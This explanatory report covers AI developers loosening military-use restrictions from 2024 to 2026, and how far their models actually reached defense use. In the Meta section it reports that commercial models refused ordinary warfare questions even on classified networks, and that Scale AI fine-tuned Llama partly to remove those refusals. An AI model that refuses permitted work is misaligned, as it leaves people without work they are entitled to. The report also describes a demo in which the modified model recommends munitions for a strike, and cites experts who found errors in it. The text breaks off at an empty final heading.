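# AI Developers' Reversals on Military Use, 2024 to 2026, as Evidence of Defense Deployment

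## What a usage policy controls and what counts as military deployment

Companies that build large AI models publish rules on what customers may do with them, and for years some of those rules barred military use. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Meta and Google each loosened such a restriction. When a developer deletes a ban on military use, it stops forbidding that use, but the deletion alone doesn't show whether the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) has bought the model or whether any unit depends on it.

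### Four kinds of rules and who can enforce them

News reports tend to use the word "policy" for four kinds of text that bind different people.

A usage policy sets rules for the customers of a hosted model, which runs on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud partner. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November 2026, bars "weapons development, procurement, or use" and any national security or intelligence work that the company has not reviewed and approved. The developer enforces such rules itself. It can monitor the systems that requests pass through and block some requests. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may also warn a user, slow the account down or close it. A developer can only enforce its rules on activity it can see, and OpenAI concedes in its principles for national security partnerships that its visibility may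 be limited in highly sensitive environments.

Both companies also reserve the right to make exceptions. OpenAI grants them case by case, each for one partner and one approved use. Anthropic may sign government contracts that tailor the restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives the example of allowing selected agencies to carry out foreign intelligence analysis while the bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance stay in force. A contract can therefore lift part of a ban for a particular customer without any change to the published policy.

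Meta lets users download its Llama models and run them on their own machines, so it can't see how they use them. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. Meta may terminate the license of anyone who breaks the policy, and that user must then delete the model. But Meta would have to learn of the breach from someone else, which is unlikely if it happens on a classified network. The policy is also a poor record of what Meta permits. Meta banned "military, warfare" and espionage uses for Llama 3, then opened Llama to US defense users in November 2024. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, released the following year, still contains the same ban.

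AI principles are a company's public statement of what it will and will not build or sell, and they bind the company only by its own choice. Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, which it dropped in February 2025, was one example. Employees and investors can press a company to keep its principles, but the company interprets them and can rewrite them. OpenAI likens its planned approach to applying its national security principles to a common law system, in which past decisions build up precedent, but OpenAI makes those decisions itself. A company can also make its principles binding on customers, as OpenAI did in October 2026 when it incorporated its national security principles into its usage policies.

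A negotiated government contract can override a usage policy or a license, and how easily depends on how the agency buys. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, describes the main purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). If an agency buys a model as ordinary commercial software, it starts from the vendor's usage policy and must bargain for anything broader. If it orders through a schedule run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, it gets the terms the GSA negotiated. An AI feature added to an existing office-software license usually comes under that license's existing terms. An other transaction agreement, which the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, is exempt from most procurement rules and contains whatever terms the two sides agree on. The Pentagon chose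 this form for its 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

A developer is less able to enforce a contract than its formal right to do so suggests. Trope points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause in defense contracts obliges a contractor to keep working until the dispute is resolved, so a company that stopped work in protest would probably be in breach. Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which governs such disputes, and Tillipman (2026) concludes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a developer then has only the remedies it negotiated. She sees more promise in technical control. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI runs them on a cloud service with its own filters and monitoring. Unlike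 a legal claim, which comes afterwards, a filter can stop a use as it happens. The published excerpts do not settle who prevails when OpenAI's filter blocks a lawful use.

### Access through other companies

A developer can reach military users without its own Pentagon contract, through cloud companies that resell models to agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes offering Claude through marketplaces that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs for government buyers. This route saves time because AWS already holds a security authorization that military units can reuse when they seek approval for their own systems.

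Defense contractors can also bring a model into military use by building it into a product that the military already buys. Claude reached classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. Tillipman explains that in such cases, the terms that govern use in the field may lie in a commercial agreement between the developer and the contractor, with different rights and remedies from a government contract. Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who access Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and to the end users of products that integrate it. OpenAI requires prior approval for companies that give others direct access to its models, but not for applications that use a model to power their own features.

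Resale makes military use harder to trace. Spending records list the company that holds the contract, which may be a reseller, so a search for the developer's name can miss the most important military use of its models. A marketplace listing shows that agencies can buy a model, but not whether any has.

### Six stages of deployment depth

Deployment depth is how far a model has moved from permission toward use in military operations. The table lists the six stages and the evidence that would establish each.

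| Stage | Public evidence that would show it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The text of the policy, license or principles, set beside the previous version | The developer; public archives |
| Contract | An award notice, a spending record or an announcement; seldom the full terms | The agency and its contractor |
| Authorization for a network | A security approval for the cloud service and for the particular system that runs on it | Pentagon security officials; the cloud company |
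| Availability to users | A working portal or product, with accounts open to identifiable units | The Pentagon; the reseller |
| Routine use | Repeat users, their tasks, and volumes over months | The Pentagon; in part the vendor, through its logs |
| Use in military operations | Official statements, testimony, court filings, or press reports from people with direct knowledge | The commands involved, largely in classified records |

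Models need not go through these stages in order, since a contractor can bring a model into a classified system before the developer has a direct contract for that work. There is also less public evidence about the deeper stages of deployment.

Permission is the best documented stage, but readers still have to compare versions of a policy to see what changed. OpenAI removed its ban on military use when it rewrote its policies on 10 January 2024. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), a note for a public archive of companies' terms, described the rewrite without mentioning the removal. OpenAI's changelog describes the update as making the policies clearer and more specific to each service.

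Evidence from the contract stage can predate any product. The War Department announced in a press release of 1 May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted that one of them, the start-up Reflection, had yet to release any model to the public.

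The only usage figures in the Pentagon's release were totals from GenAI.mil, its unclassified chatbot portal, including more than 1.3 million people who had used it within five months. That count doesn't distinguish people who logged in once from those who rely on the portal every day. Warren asked for the full contract terms with all eight companies, and asked whether the Pentagon uses AI "as part of target selection at any stage". Since a senator had to ask that in a letter, outsiders should expect to know less about the deepest stages than about the shallow ones.

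Depth matters for safety because the harm a faulty or uncontrolled model can do depends on which systems it connects to and who relies on it. A model that drafts memos under a permissive policy is less dangerous than one that proposes targets under a strict policy. OpenAI warns that once AI is embedded in operational work, human reviewers may defer to its output or lack the time to assess it. Reliance also makes a model hard to withdraw. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic told the military to stop using it.

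### Impact Levels and dollar figures

Announcements of military AI deals often mention an Impact Level (IL), the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which sets the security requirements, defines four:

- IL2: unclassified information that needs no special controls.
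- IL4: controlled unclassified information.
- IL5: controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems.
- IL6: information classified up to Secret.

The numbering has gaps because DISA eliminated levels 1 and 3 in an earlier revision, as FedScoop reported in *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The current guide does not cover work above Secret, so it does not define IL7, although the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement refers to both IL6 and IL7. Breaking Defense (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

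Approval has two steps. DISA first grants a cloud service a provisional authorization, which makes it eligible to host Pentagon data at a given level. For example, Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* covers specific products at IL5. A unit that wants to run a system on the service must then obtain an authority to operate for that system. Reports can blur these steps. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy the eight companies' AI, while Breaking Defense described the same companies' models as already approved for the networks. The Pentagon's release establishes a contract but does not document approval, which would be a later step.

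Even a confirmed impact level shows what data a system may hold but not how the system is used. An analyst could use an IL6 model to research targets or to summarize maintenance reports. DISA also allows units to choose a higher level than their data requires. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the Pentagon would use the new tools.

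Contract values should be read with similar caution. A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it, while obligated funds are what the government has legally committed so far. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four AI developers have ceilings of up to $200 million each. If, hypothetically, it had obligated $10 million under an agreement with a $200 million ceiling, it would have committed 5% of that ceiling. Obligations are better evidence of use than ceilings because they commit money that could have been spent elsewhere, but an agency can still pay for accounts that nobody opens. A small obligation doesn't prove that use is limited either, since the agency may be paying a reseller under a different contract.

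### How much a signal can prove

The likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence determines how far it should move an estimate. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if deployment is deep than if it is shallow. "Deep" means routine use or use in military operations, and "shallow" means anything short of that. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% estimate that the military uses a certain developer's models deeply. Out of 100 such developers, 30 would be deep cases and 70 shallow. If a signal appears in 80% of deep cases and 70% of shallow ones, it would appear in 24 deep cases and 49 shallow ones. Of the 73 developers with the signal, 24 would be deep cases, or about 33%. The signal has a likelihood ratio of 80/70, or about 1.14, and raises the estimate by only about three percentage points.

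A signal that appears in 90% of deep cases and 20% of shallow ones has a ratio of 4.5. It would turn up for 27 deep developers and 14 shallow ones, which raises the estimate to 27 out of 41, about 66%. The general rule uses odds:

odds after the signal = odds before it × likelihood ratio

With the stronger signal, 30/70 × 4.5 gives odds of about 1.93 to 1, which is again 66%.

Deleting a ban on military use seems to be the weaker evidence of deployment. A company has a reason to remove the ban if the military already relies on its models, but also if it has no military users and wants some. Evidence of repeated use by identifiable units should be much stronger, because a company that only hopes to sell to the military could not easily produce it.

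The absence of a signal also lowers the reader's estimate, from 30% to about 22% for the weaker signal and to about 5% for the stronger one. The fact that a developer has kept its restrictions is therefore little reason to conclude that the military is not using its models. Anthropic, for example, kept limits on military use, and Tillipman notes that it was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks.

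Several signals together can mislead if they share a cause. A company close to signing with the Pentagon may rewrite its usage policy, announce a partnership and publish a contract ceiling value within a few weeks. Because all three events come from the same negotiation, multiplying their likelihood ratios as if the events were independent overstates the evidence.

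## OpenAI removes its ban on "military and warfare" use, January 2024

OpenAI was the first of the three companies to loosen its restriction, and it did so without announcing the change. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The new version gave "develop or use weapons" as an example under a rule not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", but no longer mentioned the military.

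OpenAI replaced a ban on a whole field of activity, whatever the task, with a ban on certain results. A supply officer who used ChatGPT to process purchase orders would have broken the old rule, read plainly, but not the new one.

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported the deletion the same week. The news site quoted the old text beside the new and asked outside experts to review the changes. The year before, it had reported that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies grew more interested in its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems for "military and warfare"* included screenshots of both versions, so the change is well documented.

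### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. He cited "Don't harm others" as a broad and easily grasped principle, but would not say whether it covered all military use. He said nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into systems.

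Readability is a weak explanation for this deletion, because "military and warfare" was already short and clear, and OpenAI kept the neighboring example about weapons.

In a later email, Felix gave a more specific reason for the change, saying OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to the fuller statement in Verdict, this work was already under way, and it had been unclear whether the old wording on "military" use would have allowed it. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, discussed the same project at Davos on 16 January. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she also said OpenAI had held initial talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Semafor reported that she said the ban on developing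 weapons would stay.

Futurism quoted Makanju describing the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". That is hard to reconcile with the statement to Verdict. A blanket prohibition would mean that OpenAI had been working with a Pentagon agency despite its own policy. If the rule's scope was unclear, OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. Instead, it deleted the whole phrase, which allowed far more uses than the two projects it named.

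Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that replacing a rule about the military with one about weapons could leave OpenAI free to support the infrastructure of military operations, as long as it did not help develop a weapon in the narrow sense. She thought the distinction was disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. She also found the timing notable, given the use of AI systems in targeting in Gaza. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, saw the policy's emphasis move from safety to legal compliance, a standard that much military activity meets.

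All three were interpreting the policy's text, and none claimed to know of a military deployment that the new wording was meant to cover.

### Military access while the ban was in force

The ban did not keep OpenAI's models away from the Pentagon, because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, resells them through its Azure cloud. In June 2023, seven months before OpenAI deleted the ban, Microsoft opened GPT-4 and GPT-3 to customers of Azure Government, its cloud for public agencies, including the Defense Department. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reports that an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon office that collects and shares military research, confirmed that the center would experiment with the models. This is good evidence because it comes from a named office, but an experiment at a documentation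 center does not show that combat units used the models.

Microsoft said the models stayed in its ordinary commercial cloud. An agency's own application ran in Azure Government and sent each query to the model over Microsoft's private network, and the queries did not remain in the commercial cloud. Microsoft also recommended that agencies apply for permission to change the content filters and turn off data logging. If it approved a request to turn off logging, Microsoft stored none of that customer's prompts or the model's answers, so anyone trying to enforce a usage policy on that customer would have had little evidence to use.

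OpenAI's policy apparently did not apply there. Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies would govern any OpenAI tool the Pentagon used under a Microsoft contract (*Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military*, 2024). Two years later it repeated the point to WIRED, whose report is summarized in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. WIRED's unnamed sources said that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models on Azure during 2023. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government that year but would not say when the Pentagon got it. The claim about testing therefore rests on anonymous sources, though the official's June 2023 statement makes it easy to believe.

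Microsoft was also promoting uses much closer to combat. In October 2023 the US Space Force hosted an "AI literacy" seminar in Los Angeles, where Microsoft and OpenAI both gave presentations. One of Microsoft's slides listed "common" federal uses of OpenAI's tools. One was using the image generator DALL-E to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate troop movements and strikes. The journalist Jack Poulson found the slides on a contractor's public website. Microsoft told The Intercept that this was only a potential use and that it had not begun any such work. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch. The slides are evidence only of what Microsoft hoped to sell three months before OpenAI changed its policy.

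OpenAI also had its own link to the Pentagon. On 9 August 2023, five months before the deletion, DARPA (2023) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as collaborators in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build tools that find and fix software flaws automatically. The companies agreed to offer their technology and expertise to the teams that entered. Those teams came from outside the armed forces, so through the contest OpenAI partnered with a military agency but did not give any military unit a tool to use.

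Individual service members may have gone further on their own. When the policy changed, The Intercept looked through custom chatbots built on ChatGPT and found signs that military personnel were using them to speed up paperwork. These chatbots ran on OpenAI's own service, where its policy did apply.

The evidence is incomplete, and Pentagon records have not added to it. In *Microsoft Azure's OpenAI Service*, Heeter asked the Defense Department for its training materials and usage rules for the Azure service. The request returned "No Responsive Documents". That could mean that the department had written no such guidance, or that the office handling the request did not find it. It doesn't show that nobody was using the service.

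Clearer evidence of a purchase came after the deletion. On 30 September 2024, US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American military operations in most of Africa, explained in a document why it wanted to buy Azure services from Microsoft without considering other vendors. The Intercept obtained the document and reported on it in *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024). AFRICOM listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it considered essential to its mission, and warned that without Microsoft's AI services it would struggle to analyze large amounts of data and might make decisions too slowly. The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the request.

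The document's purpose was to justify skipping a competition, which gave AFRICOM an incentive to call Microsoft's particular features essential. The purchase, worth less than $15 million, was for cloud services in general, so the share that went to OpenAI's models could be very small. OpenAI said it had no partnership with AFRICOM and referred questions to Microsoft. OpenAI may well have had no contract with AFRICOM, but its response shows how a developer can disclaim a military customer that uses its models.

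### From permission to OpenAI's own sales

OpenAI took much longer to become a Pentagon supplier itself. In April 2024, three months after the deletion, a spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had sold no tools to the Defense Department. Over the next six months, OpenAI prepared to sell to the department. In June it appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. Its head of national security partnerships had come from the Pentagon, and in October the company published a statement of the values that guide its national security work.

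The first direct Pentagon contract that OpenAI announced was the prototype agreement of June 2025, which had a $200 million ceiling. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, reported that only $2 million of that had been obligated. He also found a $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which had attracted almost no attention. That contract was active by March 2026, but Poulson does not say when it began, so it may predate the June 2025 agreement.

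Microsoft took OpenAI's models into classified systems before OpenAI had its own agreement for classified networks. It announced on 16 April 2025 that its Azure OpenAI service had received authorization at IL6 (Microsoft, 2025). *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, after months of deliberation over whether its employees would accept this. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) dates OpenAI's agreement for classified networks to 27 February.

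The table measures each step from the deletion of the ban. Delays are rounded.

| Date | Step | Supplier | Time from the deletion | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Azure Government customers get access to GPT-4 | Microsoft | 7 months before | |
| 9 August 2023 | DARPA names OpenAI as a collaborator | OpenAI | 5 months before | 2 months |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI deletes the ban | | | 5 months |
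| 30 September 2024 | AFRICOM justifies buying Azure with OpenAI tools | Microsoft | 9 months after | 9 months |
| 16 April 2025 | Microsoft announces IL6 authorization | Microsoft | 15 months after | 6½ months |
| June 2025 | OpenAI signs a direct Pentagon agreement | OpenAI | 17 months after | 2 months |
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT for GenAI.mil | OpenAI | 25 months after | 8 months |
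| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI signs its classified agreement | OpenAI | 25½ months after | 18 days |

Microsoft reached each comparable stage before OpenAI. OpenAI's models were authorized for Secret workloads on Microsoft's Azure ten months before OpenAI signed its own classified agreement. Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for the military's classified systems until then. Both statements can be correct if Gizmodo's counts only developers with their own arrangements, but a reader who saw only Gizmodo's would conclude that OpenAI's models could not be used on those networks.

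The 17 months between the deletion and OpenAI's June 2025 agreement with the Pentagon are weak evidence of how eager the company was, because the timing seems to have depended more on the Pentagon's program than on any company's policy. The Pentagon signed similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI in the same year, although the four companies had very different histories on military work.

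The last two dates are those of an announcement and a signature, not of use. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still reported that access as news on 1 September 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI's announcement.

### What the policy forbids in late 2026

OpenAI has revised the policy several times since January 2024. The version that takes effect on 20 November 2026 lists specific prohibitions and no longer contains the old ban or the general rule against harming others that replaced it. The prohibitions include violence, weapons work (including conventional weapons), damage to other people's systems or property, and automating high-stakes national security actions without human review. The policy also prohibits national security, intelligence and law enforcement work without OpenAI's approval.

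The approval rule predates the 2026 revision, which extended it to law enforcement. A copy of OpenAI's policy dated October 2025 already required review for national security and intelligence purposes. In less than three years, OpenAI went from banning military use to not mentioning it, and then to deciding on it case by case.

That approval can extend to combat. OpenAI does not categorically exclude offensive military operations or targeting work in the principles that the policy now incorporates. It calls for heightened scrutiny of systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process. It also holds that appropriate human judgment does not require a person to approve each action, as long as people have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on the system's use. OpenAI wrote in its October 2024 statement that its policies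 prohibit using AI to cause harm, but in the 2026 principles it accepts that protecting people can involve force and leaves the decision to use it to governments that answer to their publics.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three restrictions in the company's Pentagon agreement: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI describes these as consistent with the principles. But the restriction on autonomous weapons looks stricter than the principles, which appear to allow a weapon to select and engage targets by itself within limits that people have authorized.

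How OpenAI interprets its ban on weapons matters as much as the ban's wording. Early in 2026 the company joined a team led by Applied Intuition in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop swarms of autonomous drones that respond to voice commands. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, OpenAI's models would turn the spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy. The company still forbids the development and use of weapons, but its role in the contest comes close to the contribution to military command and control that Suchman predicted in 2024.

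Later evidence also supports Khlaaf's point about legality. When Amnesty International asked about OpenAI's rules, OpenAI (2026) answered that it prohibits illegal activity such as war crimes, genocide and mass domestic surveillance, and requires appropriate human review of high-stakes decisions. A lawful strike that a human commander has approved would violate neither rule.

### Use under way or preparation for sales

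OpenAI may have deleted the ban to match military use that had already begun, or to allow sales it hoped to make.

Some military use predated the policy change. OpenAI cited the DARPA project as work in progress, at least one Pentagon office had said it would experiment with GPT-4, and service members seem to have been using ChatGPT for paperwork. But most of this did not depend on OpenAI's policy. According to Microsoft, its own terms governed everything on Azure, so use there could continue without any change to OpenAI's rules. The publicly known use before January 2024 was also limited to experiments, a contest for outside teams and office chores.

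The DARPA project best supports the first reading, because it involved OpenAI directly and the old ban arguably prohibited it. But it explains only part of the change, since OpenAI had worked on the contest for five months without changing the policy and could have permitted that work with a much narrower amendment.

The second reading explains more of the evidence. Felix said that the company wanted the ability to discuss national security work, which suggests that it did not yet have such business. OpenAI said in April 2024 that it had sold the Pentagon nothing, and it then added people with national security experience and signed contracts. Those later events can't prove what it intended in January, since it might have revised its policy for one cybersecurity project and only later decided to pursue a larger market. There is also reason for some caution about OpenAI's denials. The company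 was under criticism at the time, and one denial ruled out only partnerships with defense agencies "for such purposes" as the battlefield uses on Microsoft's slide.

If OpenAI had kept the ban, the Defense Technical Information Center could still have run its experiments and AFRICOM could still have bought its Azure services, because both dealt with Microsoft. But OpenAI could not have signed the 2025 agreement or offered ChatGPT on GenAI.mil without making an exception to its published policy or openly contradicting it.

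## Meta opens Llama to US defense users, November 2024

Meta announced its change openly but left its published ban on military use in place. On 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company was making its Llama models available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to the companies supporting them.

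The ban, which was still in Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 in August 2026, also covers nuclear applications and activities subject to US arms export rules. Meta granted approval to more than a dozen agencies and contractors instead of rewriting the ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Deccan Herald called the move an exception to the policy. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites other government agencies and their partners to request permission for prohibited uses, and it considers these requests case by case.

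Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully, but he did not explain what limits applied to approved users. Meta's policy separately bans weapon development, and he did not say whether the exception covered that too.

In late 2024, Meta extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the US partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union, as its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan (2025), announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*.

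Clegg named 14 partners, among them Palantir, Anduril, Booz Allen and Leidos. He described national security work by six of them.

| Partner | Claimed work with Llama |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Synthesizing aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can diagnose faults faster |
| Scale AI | Fine-tuning the model to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities |
| Lockheed Martin | Generating code, analyzing data and improving business processes |
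| AWS and Microsoft | Hosting the model on secure clouds for sensitive government data |
| IBM | Bringing the model to data centers and clouds that national security agencies manage themselves |

He named no military unit as a user.

### Open weights and the limits of a license

Llama is an open-weight model, which means Meta publishes its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce answers. A contractor can download the weights, move them to a closed network, train the model further on classified documents and run it on its own servers without contacting Meta again. Kaplan gave this as the reason Llama suits defense work, since governments don't have to send sensitive data to an AI company and can even run the model on a device in the field.

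Meta therefore cannot stop or count military use. A downloaded copy keeps working after Meta terminates the license, and a single download could serve one engineer trying out the model or a whole command.

Meta also can't make users keep the model's refusals. Scale AI, a data company and defense contractor, built a version of Llama 3 called Defense Llama partly to remove them. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that commercial models refused some questions about warfare even on classified networks, and that an officer in an exercise might get the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution". Scale trained Llama further on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policies, then used human feedback to give it the tone of an intelligence report. If Llama had run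 only on Meta's servers, Scale would have needed Meta's help to do this. In a demonstration, Defense Llama answered a question about which munition to use on a hardened building near a civilian facility, while another company's model shown beside it declined.

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. With open weights, enforcement depends almost entirely on whether users care about breaking the license. A contractor such as Lockheed Martin, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, has much more reason to want Meta's permission than a foreign army does. Meta's ban therefore probably restrained the American companies that Meta later exempted more than it restrained anyone else.

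### Llama in Chinese military research

Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters published evidence that researchers linked to China's military had already adapted Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to create ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

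The paper is evidence only of an experiment, because the researchers did not specify whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service. They claimed that it outperformed some other models but did not explain how they had measured performance. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they had achieved much. She called their 100,000 military dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (fragments of text) that developers use to train most models. But her comparison understates the benefit of open weights, which let the researchers start with a model that Meta had already trained on a huge amount of text, so they needed only enough data to specialize it.

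Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker that the US government links to the PLA. The researchers had used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama to process data for the police.

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a later statement in which Meta called the role of one outdated model "irrelevant" because China was investing heavily in AI and Chinese companies were releasing their own open models. If that is right, the ban mattered little to China's progress, whether or not Meta could enforce it.

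Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the news in arguing for the ENFORCE Act, an export control bill. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the bill could effectively stop American developers from releasing open-weight models.

Meyer thought Meta could not have assembled so many partners in a few days, so its announcement was probably not a response to the Reuters report. But he did think Meta wanted to counter that kind of criticism. Clegg's post supports him, because in it Clegg argues at length that American open models should become the world standard before Chinese ones do. Meta therefore had a reason to advertise military partners even if the military was barely using Llama, which makes the announcement weaker evidence of deployment.

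### Evidence of use by US forces

On the day Meta announced the exception, Tadross told DefenseScoop that "some users from combatant commands and other military groups" already had access to Defense Llama on certain networks. (Combatant commands direct US military operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare.) Tadross would not name the networks or the units. DefenseScoop also reported that Scale had developed the model over the preceding year and that officials were experimenting with it in several classified environments.

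If he was right, Meta made its permission public on 4 November but had probably given it earlier. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) credits a collaboration with Meta and includes a statement from Meta's chief strategy officer, so Meta evidently knew about Scale's work. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the known military use before the policy change mostly went through Microsoft under Microsoft's terms.

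The evidence comes from Scale, the company selling the product, and it shows access and experiments rather than routine use. Scale also offered the model to customers as "available for integration" into command systems and intelligence tools.

Scale's advertising is even weaker evidence. Its website showed Defense Llama recommending guided bombs for an F-35B to drop on a concrete building while limiting collateral damage. The Intercept (2024) showed the example to munitions experts, who found technical errors in it, including a 500-pound penetrating bomb that doesn't exist in the US arsenal. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, was certain that no US targeting cell used a language model to choose weapons in this way. Bryant had left the service and could not have known about every unit, and his objection concerned only the choice of weapons, so it doesn't rule out the use of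 Defense Llama for intelligence summaries or early planning. When The Intercept asked whether any customer chose weapons this way, Scale did not answer, but said the image was not meant to represent the product's real answers. It later added the caption "for demo purposes only".

Lockheed Martin reported the largest number of users. Its engineers had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's premises. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using the tool. That is substantial use by a defense contractor, but the employees are not troops, and many of them may have started using the tool before Llama was added.

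The Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which the Army introduced in May 2025, is a better example of a fielded product. This chatbot service runs on a platform from the contractor Ask Sage and gives users a choice of models. Executive Gov, a trade publication, lists one of them as "LLM3A.3.3", apparently a misprint for Llama 3.3. That reading is more likely because Kaplan later named Ask Sage as a Llama partner. In June the Pentagon's AI office awarded Ask Sage another $10 million to open the workspace to combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025).

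*Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an article the U.S. Army produced with the workspace itself, mentions using it to draft press releases and reclassify personnel descriptions. The workspace includes models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral as well as Llama, so its popularity doesn't show how often users chose Llama.

Ten months after the announcement, Meta's Kaplan wrote that Llama had helped to develop tools for the US military, but his example was a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command to speed up routine repairs. None of these sources gives the number of service members who use Llama.

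### Meta's place in defense by 2026

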